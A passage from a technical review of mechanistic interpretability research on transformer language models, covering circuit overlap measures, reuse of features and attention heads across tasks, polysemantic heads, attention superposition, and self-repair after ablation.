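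A later study, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), supports the idea that the signal from the inhibition heads does not depend on the material. Again using GPT-2 Small, the researchers split the weight matrix of each inhibition head into simple parts, each of which can write along only one direction. One or two of these parts carried most of the signal to a mover head. When the researchers replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one such direction, the mover head avoided either the first or the second name in the sentence, depending on the multiple, regardless of what the names were. The direction came from the model's weights rather than the sentence, so it contained no information about the names. Because the signal specifies a position, it could apply equally well to a list of colors or objects. In a task that required the model to recall an item from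 a list, interventions based on this mechanism often improved accuracy by more than 20%.

### One addition feature in unrelated texts

Reuse also occurs at the level of single features. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It describes the computation using features extracted by an auxiliary network related to the sparse autoencoders used on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features estimate the sum, while others work out its last digit. One of the last-digit features is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it activates features for a sum ending in 5.

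The same feature is active in texts that contain no explicit addition problem. One is a table of astronomical measurements. A measurement period starts at minute 6, earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45. Another is a table in which a cost rises from $26,880 to $35,820. (The paper gives the increase as $8,970, but it is $8,940. The feature's relevance presumably lies in the thousands, where 26 plus roughly 9 makes 35.)

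In the third and least obvious example, a citation refers to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The Anthropic researchers tested this case by replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. For the two tables, the evidence is that the feature is active and that addition would explain why.

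In each of these texts, it is useful for the model to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature has one meaning and serves many tasks, so component reuse does not require polysemanticity. The feature might look polysemantic to someone who saw only a list of the texts, since star tables, costs and citations have little in common. This conclusion applies only to the feature, because the neurons that carry it may well respond to other things too.

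The same addition feature can also have different effects on later computation. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the model correctly outputs 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9. When the context shows that another step is needed, they also supply 9 to the multiplication circuits as an intermediate result. The features mean the same thing in both cases.

### What an overlap figure depends on

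The 78% figure is an intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index. It divides the number of parts that two circuits share by the number that belong to at least one. Dividing by the size of the smaller circuit instead would give 25 out of 28, or 89%. The corresponding figure for the greater-than and indirect-object circuits, 3 out of 18 or 17%, divides by the size of the greater-than circuit alone. As an intersection over union, it would be about 7%. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact solution for quantifying overlap.

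The measured overlap also depends on the threshold for including a part. In larger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues compared only the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, five of the ten heads on the indirect-object list acted as mover or negative mover heads in both tasks, but had too small a direct effect on the color task to be included in its list. A head can also be left out because another head takes over when the first is disturbed.

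A looser threshold can reduce the overlap as well as increase it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons most important for arithmetic written as symbols, as computer code and as word problems. As the lists of top-ranked neurons grew longer, the overlap among all three rose and then fell, because the lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. The measured overlap in the same model can therefore be high or low, depending on the cutoff.

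The measured overlap between two circuits also depends on whether we count heads, neurons or connections. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched again for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that repeat both names. The new circuit had the same 26 nodes as the original, but 120 connections instead of 110. When the sentence mentioned the indirect object three times, the circuit had 130 connections. The overlap with the original circuit was 100% for nodes in both cases, but 92% and 85% for connections.

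Overlap figures from circuits of different sizes are hard to compare, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. They identified a circuit for each operation by selecting individual neuron activations. Most pairs had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The largest circuit contained 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.24. Most of the circuits were smaller, so chance would explain less of their overlap, but we cannot judge the figures without knowing the sizes.

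### Whether one task's circuit can do another task

A more direct test is to keep only the circuit for one task, disable the rest of the model, and see how well the circuit performs another task. A circuit's faithfulness is the extent to which it preserves the full model's performance. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) argue in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that overlap between circuits is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. They compared two automatic methods of finding circuits in GPT-2 Small. Both recovered many of the nodes in reference circuits found by causal interventions, but on many tasks one method's circuits were more faithful than the other's.

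Mondorf and colleagues found a similar mismatch between tasks. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had some of the highest overlaps, between 0.36 and 0.42, but they transferred to other tasks less well than most circuits did.

Transfer scores can mislead too, particularly if two tasks often have the same answer. When Mondorf and colleagues tested the copying circuit on swapping the first and last symbols, it scored 0.64 out of 1 over the whole string, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers. The circuit was copying the string, which gets most symbols right because most stay in place in a swap.

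Disabling the rest of the model can also create an ability that the model does not have. Nainani and colleagues found that the original indirect-object circuit did better than GPT-2 Small on sentences that repeat both names. In the full model, some heads receive information about both repeated names and attend to each about equally. The isolated circuit did better because the test had cut the paths that carry information about the repeated indirect object, which left only the subject to suppress, and the full model does not solve the task this way.

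Conversely, a small overlap does not prove that two tasks are independent. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Some circuits with little overlap still transferred to each other's tasks. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few important connections may support several tasks. If so, a count that treats every connection equally would understate their role.

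Their results also depended on how many connections they kept. When they kept the top 2.5%, the circuit for spelling out an expression, such as "2 * 1 + 3", could also calculate its value reasonably well. It calculated less well when they kept only the smallest set of connections that could still spell out expressions well. The top 2.5% had probably included connections that spelling out does not need.

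### How far reuse extends

Kisako and colleagues found that circuits matched most closely between tasks that require the same ability. For example, calculating with digits and calculating with number words used relatively similar circuits. Arithmetic and purely linguistic tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, used largely separate ones, even for two tasks that seem to call for similar analysis. A circuit that identified which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first could not find the corresponding word in a short sentence, and the circuit for the sentence task also failed on the arithmetic one.

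de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, looked at what happens when a change of format makes the same problems harder. They tested 13 models on sums written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, but only 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's answer.

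The average overlap with the neurons for digits was 0.145 in English, 0.078 in Spanish and 0.069 in Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each set also belong to the other. All three averages are lower than Mondorf and colleagues' 0.20 to 0.30, but much higher than the roughly 0.005 expected for two random sets of 1% of the neurons.

Models whose neurons for digits and English overlapped more tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). Within a model, the problems in words that it solved generally engaged the neurons for digits more strongly than those it got wrong. An intervention on those neurons supported this result, so the evidence goes beyond overlap. When a model barely used these neurons, it almost always failed, but using them did not guarantee success. Reuse can therefore help predict errors, but as de Varda and colleagues acknowledge,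 it does not reveal what the shared neurons compute.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen warn against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new experimental setting. Their experiments on the model Pythia-410M had mixed results. They selected eight attention heads using artificial prompts that contained different numbers of two symbols. They then gave the model a set of reports in English and asked whether more of them supported one state than another. Ablating the eight heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers.

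The heads therefore kept some influence after a large change in the material. But changing the order of the symbols sometimes had a larger effect than the English result would suggest. Li and colleagues selected heads using one order, then used patching to test whether those heads could reproduce the effect of the symbol counts in another. A score of 1 means exact reproduction, and a negative score means that patching did worse than leaving the model alone. The scores ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84, depending on the pair of orders.

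## Attention heads that do several jobs and are called polysemantic

The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium copy names in one task and colors in another, but some attention heads seem to do quite different things in different texts. A well-documented example is head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B (L12H0). Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found in *Successor Heads* that it makes the model more likely to predict the next item in an ordered sequence. It favors "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday", and "February" when it attends to "January".

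To find successor heads, Gould and colleagues took tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months, days and letters. They passed each token through the model's first MLP block and then through a single head, as if the head attended to nothing else. They called the head a successor head if the result favored the next item over every other item in the sequence for more than half of the tokens. They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

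So far this is one operation with many uses. Gould and colleagues found features that seem to encode the last digit of an item's position, so "32", "February" and "twelve" share one. Swapping one of these features for another often changed the head's output to match, though not for days or letters. But L12H0 also helps with acronyms, which have little to do with counting.

### Four behaviors of one head

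Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 random passages of 512 tokens each. At every position, they replaced the head's output with its average, but only in the final sum from which the model makes its prediction. Later components still received the normal output, so this measured the head's direct effect. Wherever the replacement made the prediction worse, they compared the correct next token with the tokens the head attended to most and sorted the cases into four behaviors.

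Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit to prediction, and 28.7% fitted none of the four behaviors. Acronyms, copying and greater-than made up the remaining third. Gould and colleagues then repeated the measurement with other kinds of ablation. The table gives the results from replacing the head's output with its output on another, randomly chosen text.

| Behavior | Attended token and correct answer | Direct effect | Effect through later components | Total effect |
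|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | "14", then "15" | 33% | 5.8% | 30% |
| Acronym | "Defense", then "OSD" | 11% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Greater-than | "first", then "third" | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Copying | A word, then the same word | 11% | 8% | 6.2% |

Of the four behaviors, succession explains the most of the head's direct effect, but not of its effect through later components. All four together explain at most 28% of that indirect effect.

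It is also doubtful that L12H0 has four separate jobs. Successor heads generally favor later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so the greater-than behavior may be a by-product of succession. Copying was almost absent from the cases in which L12H0 did more than any other head to promote the correct token. That leaves succession and acronyms, the two behaviors that Gould and colleagues emphasize.

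### From neurons to heads

Gould and colleagues describe L12H0 as "interpretably polysemantic", by which they mean that it "performs multiple distinct, interpretable functions". They cite Olah and colleagues' work on vision models and Elhage and colleagues' toy networks as precedents. In those studies, a neuron was polysemantic because of what it responded to, whereas the new definition concerns what a component does. The evidence for L12H0 also concerns what the head does, since it comes from ablation. In this report's terms, L12H0 is a case of component reuse with different operations.

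In 2023, Janiak, Mathwin and Heimersheim had already called another head polysemantic. That head is in a four-layer model with no MLP blocks, and *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, the paper they were following up, had called it a "multi-function head". They tested three of its behaviors by forcing it to attend only to the start of the text. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 25% where the head normally finds what followed an earlier copy of the current token, from 100% to 4% where it looks for a line of code with deeper indentation, and from 100% to 80% where it attends to the last few tokens. These results show that the head contributes to three kinds of prediction, which the term "multi-function" already described well enough.

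*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) calls neurons and heads polysemantic if they appear to "represent multiple unrelated concepts or perform different functions depending on the input". This definition covers both meanings of the term, and evidence of either is enough to meet it.

### A survey of 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues used this definition in a survey of every attention head in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of all the heads laid end to end, so each feature's direction has 12 sections, one per head. They estimated how much of a feature came from each head by dividing the length of that head's section by the total length of all 12. They then inspected by hand the ten features with the highest estimated shares for each head.

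In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Kissane and colleagues concluded that the other 130, or about 90%, perform at least two different tasks.

The abstract gives this figure as "at least 90%". It could be too low because a head's second job might not appear among its top ten features, so Kissane and colleagues regard ten related features as only weak evidence of a single job. It could also be too high because, as they acknowledge, they may have missed what some heads' features had in common, and the autoencoder may have learned some misleading features.

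Another problem is that one operation can produce many features. An induction head, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, could have one feature for copying "board" and others for other words. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features like this, and anyone who knows about induction heads can see that they belong together. If the operation were less familiar, its features might well look unrelated.

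It can be hard to judge whether a head does several jobs or one, as with a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that this head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found no multiple-choice questions among the texts that activate it most. In sentiment classification and dialogue, the features that determined where the head attended differed from those for multiple choice. But the head's weights brought the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream. In every case examined, the head then copied content from the token it attended to. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has one general job, repeating earlier content that is about to become relevant, though they are not fully convinced.

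Kissane and colleagues did check one head without using the autoencoder. The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps complete web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". They built a set of texts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, removing head 10.2 increased prediction error more than removing any other head in the layer. This is good evidence that the head contributes to both tasks, but it covers only one head out of 130. And as with the calculator's adding routine, we can't tell from the two faults whether the head performs one operation or two.

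Some heads that look inconsistent in narrow tests have one main job. *Copy Suppression* examines head 10.7 in the same model. If earlier components predict a word that has already occurred in the text, this head makes the word less likely. That mechanism explains 76.9% of the head's impact across the training data. It also explains why studies of several narrow tasks had found heads that seemed to favor wrong answers.

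### Why people use one word for both

A reasonable defense of the wider usage is that a head that handles succession and acronyms is hard to label for much the same reasons as a neuron that responds to cats and cars. No single short label is right, and a label based on one set of texts will mislead people about what the component does on others. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, adds that ablating a head with several functions shows that the head matters, but not which function was responsible.

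Sparse autoencoders, a response to neurons with several meanings, can also be used on attention heads. Kissane and colleagues use them to avoid having to treat a head as the unit of explanation. Representing is also harder to separate from doing in a head than in a neuron, because a head's job is to move information. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs that where a head's information comes from and what information it moves are linked, and they argue for studying the two together.

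The wider usage does little harm as a warning against simple labels, but it causes problems when people also carry over the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons. The 2026 review does this when it states that networks represent more features than they have dimensions and that "this phenomenon extends to attention". Its example is the head that Janiak and colleagues studied, but their experiments measured accuracy on three kinds of text. They did not count features or dimensions, or measure any overlap.

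### Room for several jobs

A neuron always adds the same direction to the residual stream, because its output weights are fixed. A head's output instead depends on the tokens the head attends to, and in GPT-2 Small it can vary in 64 dimensions.

Suppose a head writes information about digits along (1, 0) and information about web addresses along (0, 1). If it writes the first at strength 3 and the second at strength 2, its output is (3, 2). Later components can recover both numbers exactly because the directions are perpendicular. Now suppose a neuron with output weights (1, 1) responds to both digits and web addresses. At an activation of 3, it writes (3, 3) whether digits or web addresses activated it, so later components need other information to distinguish the two cases.

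Luger and colleagues explicitly agree that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. They say a neuron cannot be, because other neurons have to resolve its ambiguity, which they regard as superposition by definition. This claim is too strong if superposition means having more features than dimensions. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45°, neither neuron's meaning could be resolved without the other, but the layer had enough dimensions for both features.

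Networks trained on artificial data sometimes use one attention head for several jobs. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers that have to track several independent hidden processes, each represented in its own perpendicular part of the residual stream. Even though the representations were separate, some heads contributed to several processes. Other heads specialized, or combined to serve a single process. The arrangement depended on the number of heads, the data and the course of training.

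Two jobs in the same head can still conflict when their outputs are perpendicular, because the head's attention weights at each position must add up to 1. Suppose that one job gives its target token a score of 4, and the only other token has a score of 0. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the target gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 0.98. If a second job adds a third token with a score of 4, the first target's weight falls to e⁴/(2e⁴ + 1), or just under 0.5. The first job's output is then only about half as strong.

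In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split attention heads into perpendicular parts, yet describe the results as "superposed". They use singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts with perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions. In GPT-2 Small's head 9.6, which helps to name the indirect object, one part separates names from actions, giving names an average value of about +3.5 and words such as "went" about −4.4. Another part responds strongly to names, and a third to the first token of the text.

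The method always produces perpendicular directions, so we can't infer from their being perpendicular whether the head's jobs overlap. The parts may also be steps in a single task rather than separate jobs. When Ahmad and colleagues kept only about 9% of the model's directions for the indirect-object task, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70, so a small selection preserves much of the behavior. But they acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes.

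### A surprise about succession and acronyms

Gould and colleagues found it surprising, in light of research on superposition, that one head handles both succession and acronyms, because the two tasks do not occur in completely different contexts. For example, a text containing "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with "Second" or with "FLC".

The reasoning for this seems to be that features can share dimensions with little interference if they rarely occur together. If the same holds for tasks, we should expect one head to do two tasks only if they rarely arise at the same point in a text.

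But the theory is about features with overlapping directions, not about tasks. If L12H0 writes its outputs for succession and acronyms in perpendicular directions, they don't interfere in this way, however often they occur together. Gould and colleagues did not measure the overlap, so we can't tell whether the outputs would interfere if they did occur together.

The theory also does not require features that share dimensions to occur in completely different contexts. When Elhage and colleagues' network stored features in pairs, each feature was present in 20% of the inputs, independently of the others, so both features in a pair were present in 4%. One phrase with two possible continuations does not show that succession and acronyms occur together even that often.

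One could extend the theory to heads and predict that, if two jobs compete for attention or write in overlapping directions, training favors putting them in the same head when they seldom arise together. L12H0 would be evidence against this prediction only if its jobs competed for attention or wrote in overlapping directions, and also often arose together.

### Superposition across heads

Researchers also use the term "attention-head superposition", usually for something that happens across a whole layer. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes it as a compression scheme that would let a layer carry out more behaviors than it has heads. Each behavior might then depend on several heads, each of which might also take part in other behaviors.

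In 2023, Anthropic built a toy model to produce superposition across attention heads. The model had to learn skip-trigrams, rules that predict a token from the current token and one earlier token. Some rules shared an earlier token but required different predictions. The part of a head that determines what it writes receives only the earlier token, so a single head seemed unable to distinguish these rules. Because there were more rules than heads, the model apparently had to combine heads in superposition.

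*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* reports that Anthropic revised its account after analyzing a simpler model with two heads. A comment published with that post argues that one head that copies and another that suppresses copying can do the whole task, and that superposition seemed necessary only because each rule was treated as a separate behavior. The comment cautions that researchers may simply not understand the algorithm the model is implementing.

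Jermyn and colleagues looked for the effect in a real 18-layer language model. They trained an auxiliary network to imitate an attention layer using 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of any heads. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. For the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features were harder to interpret.

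This suggests that some behaviors are spread over several heads, and Jermyn and colleagues count it as moderate support for superposition. But behaviors could be spread this way without a shortage of dimensions. Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model.

### Testing two jobs for interference

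Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the clearest candidate for a test. Researchers had studied it because it helps calculate the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of years, such as "1" and "776". When they plotted the head's internal vectors along their main directions of variation, the three behaviors formed separate clusters.

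This makes it likely that the head has three jobs. But clusters can be separate without being perpendicular, and the plots don't show which differences later components use. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether superposition is involved. They propose replacing the head with three heads that each perform one job and checking whether together they reproduce the original output. If they do, that would confirm that the jobs can be separated, but researchers would still have to measure the interference between them.

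To do that, an experimenter would first have to find the directions that later components read for each job and measure how much those directions overlap. The more they overlap, the more one job's output would interfere with what later components read for the other.

The experimenter would then need texts that require both jobs at the same position, such as "the First Limited Corporation" for L12H0, and would compare the reading for each job with its value when the other job is absent. Holding the attention weights fixed would separate the effects of overlapping outputs from those of competition for attention. Even overlapping outputs would not show that the model had run out of dimensions.

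*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few are needed for any given input. One attention head in this model puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. It also attends to earlier punctuation and line breaks, and a different piece of its weights helps produce that behavior. Each behavior also appears in other heads. Removing one piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended strongly to them.

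Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how much different heads that attend to recent tokens overlap in what they read and write. They gave more weight to directions in which the data vary a lot, because overlap matters little in directions that the model hardly uses. The overlap was close to chance or slightly below it for reading, and close to chance or slightly above it for writing. The same kind of measurement, applied to two jobs within one head, would show whether the jobs have separate directions or have to share them.

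## Heads that take over when another head is removed

In GPT-2 Small's circuit for naming the indirect object, three name-mover heads copy the right name into the prediction. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) checked for other heads with the same job by ablating all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. The margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one fell by only 5%.

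Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the greatest direct influence on the lead after the ablation and called them backup name-mover heads. In the intact model, four of these closely resembled the ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

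Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups therefore contribute something in the intact model, but much less than they do after the name movers are removed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and also held the backups at their normal outputs, so they could not respond, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

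The response also depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more their removal mattered once the name movers were gone, and the backups came near the top. When they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, which disturbed the model about as much, the backups no longer stood out in the ranking.

### Direct and total effects

A head's direct effect is what its output adds to an answer's score with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when an experimenter removes the head and lets later components respond.

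Suppose the right answer has a score of 10, and one head adds 3 of those points. If nothing else changed, removing the head would leave 7. Instead, the score falls only to 9. The head has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1, so something else has made up 2 points. Researchers call this self-repair. The two effects alone don't tell us where the 2 points came from, and there are at least three possibilities.

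| Source of the 2 points | Score with the head | Score without the head |
|---|---|---|
| A second head starts to help | 3 + 0 + 7 = 10 | 0 + 2 + 7 = 9 |
| A second head stops opposing the answer | 3 − 2 + 9 = 10 | 0 + 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Rescaling enlarges everything that is left | 3 + 7 = 10 | 7 × 9/7 = 9 |

In the first two rows, the middle number is the second head's contribution and the last is the contribution of everything else. Another head takes over the removed head's job only in the first row. In the second, a head that was suppressing the answer suppresses it less because there is less to counteract. In the third, no other component changes its output.

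### How much a model makes up

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole layer of attention heads with that layer's output on a different prompt, then recorded the score of the answer that had been most likely in the intact model.

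For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

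Late MLP blocks also responded. In the intact model, they often lowered the score of the most likely answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. When a middle layer was ablated, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. After early ablations, most of the response came from attention. After the ablation of layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from reduced erasure, so at that depth the repair looks like the second row of the table rather than the first.

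Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may have contributed to it in GPT-2 Small.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They tested models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, in most cases on a million tokens. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the models made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes a model overcompensated and did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda therefore give no overall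 figure comparable to the 70%.

They did find a source of repair that involves no other head. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number, S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a helpful head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds,

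change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

If the original score is 15, the head adds 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The 2% rescaling makes up more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole score, of which the head contributes only a small share.

In Pythia-160M, no head or MLP block comes after the last layer's attention heads, so only normalization can compensate when one of them is removed. Zeroing the output of one of these heads sometimes even raised the score of the correct token.

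Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the repair. In the example with a direct effect of 3 and a repair of 2, the first description gives 0.9 points and the second gives 0.6. Rushing and Nanda present the figure as rough, and it depends on limiting each measurement to between 0 and 100%.

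Part of the remaining repair comes from small numbers of neurons that oppose the head's effect less once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the final MLP block compensated for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. For a head in Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible varied between prompts, and none was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

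### Degeneracy, redundancy or an artifact

Redundant backups would behave like the name movers on every text, while degenerate backups would do so only on some. Self-repair could also be an artifact of putting the model into a state it never reaches by itself. In that case, the size of the effect should depend heavily on the ablation method, and we would learn little from it about how the intact model works.

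The backup heads attended to different names from one another even on the same kind of sentence, so they are not duplicates. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, these heads sometimes move names even in the intact model. They tentatively suggest that several heads can respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the earliest one to do the job also marks it as done. On this account, removing that head leaves the signal for a later head to act on.

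This kind of takeover fits degeneracy, but between components rather than whole circuits. According to Rushing and Nanda, the backup heads replace only the final copying step and depend on the same earlier signal as the name movers.

Part of self-repair seems to be an artifact, most clearly the part caused by rescaling. Zero ablation makes rescaling worse because it often changes the length of the residual stream more than other ablations do. The choice of method can matter even more. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zero ablation and replacement with activations from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. But rescaling does not explain most of the backups' increase in importance, since they retained about 80% of it when Gong and colleagues kept the normalization fixed at its original values.

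Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue more broadly against the idea that other parts switch on after damage. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it cannot show whether a part switched on or was responding all along. They therefore changed the signal by degrees. They tested four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict.

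The experimenters set these neurons to different values of a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = 0 they carry no information about the verdict, and at λ = −1 they have the values that belong to the opposite statement. For a later part of the model, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution to the right verdict, E, at each dose. If a part switched on only after damage, E would stay flat and then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 parts they tested followed a nearly straight line,

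E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part's contribution at λ = 0 and γ is a fixed slope. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. For 52 of the 68, γ was negative, which means that they contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these parts counterweights. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for the indirect object, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

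These results are good evidence that the response is gradual, at least on this one kind of question. They are weaker evidence that no part takes over, because the slope does not distinguish the first two rows of the table. A head with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 when the signal is gone. A head with own = 0 and γ = −2 contributes −2 in the intact model and 0 when the signal is gone. Both count as counterweights, but only the second opposes the answer in the intact model.

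The backups in GPT-2 Small look more like the first kind, because Gong and colleagues found that their combined contribution was already positive before the name movers were removed. The examples that Ahmad and colleagues feature from the four newer models are of the second kind. One neuron in Gemma went from −2.1 to +3.9 as they removed the signal and then reversed it more and more strongly. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies measured different effects on different material.

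Some of this opposition occurs in newer models during normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added to the residual stream. The strength of the reversal depended on the strength of that addition. Ablating a layer in one of these models should therefore produce some apparent repair even if no other part can do that layer's job. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers.

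### Two induction heads that looked like duplicates

Experimenters can also test for duplicates by changing the text instead of removing a part. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. In a text of the form "ABC … AB", an induction head attends to the C and copies it. Language models contain many induction heads, and researchers had wondered why the models need so many that seem to do the same thing.

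Kissane and colleagues noticed that the features most closely tied to head 5.1 became active when at least two tokens in a row were repeated. They tested this with an induction score, the average attention a head gives to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. On random tokens, head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 on short repeats. Head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 on short repeats but more than 0.7 on long ones.

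They then took real texts with long repeats and replaced the A in the second "AB" with a random token, so that only the B still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

These heads attend to the same token after a long repeat, but after a short one only head 5.5 does so reliably. Duplicates would have responded to the change in length in the same way, so these heads are not redundant, and they behave as we would expect degenerate parts to.

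But an induction score measures where a head attends, not what it contributes. To establish degeneracy, an experimenter would have to ablate each head alone, and then both together, on texts with long repeats. Only removing both should do much harm, as with the calculator's two routes to a product. On short repeats, removing head 5.5 should do much more harm than removing head 5.1.

We can't assume that the heads would pass this test. Rushing and Nanda remark that induction heads do not seem to benefit from self-repair, although they call this observation anecdotal. Gong and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, they completed circuits by adding the induction heads whose importance grew most after other heads were removed, which worked better than adding random heads.

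The relation between two heads can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two heads in the very small model Pythia-14M that attend to words clarifying an ambiguous word. After 2,000 training steps, ablating both heads damaged the layer's representations much more than ablating either one. Each head may have compensated when the other was removed, or each may just have contributed part of the result. By the end of training, ablating one particular head did nearly as much damage as ablating both, so the other head added little that the first did not already provide.

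### Routes that suffice and routes that supply a part

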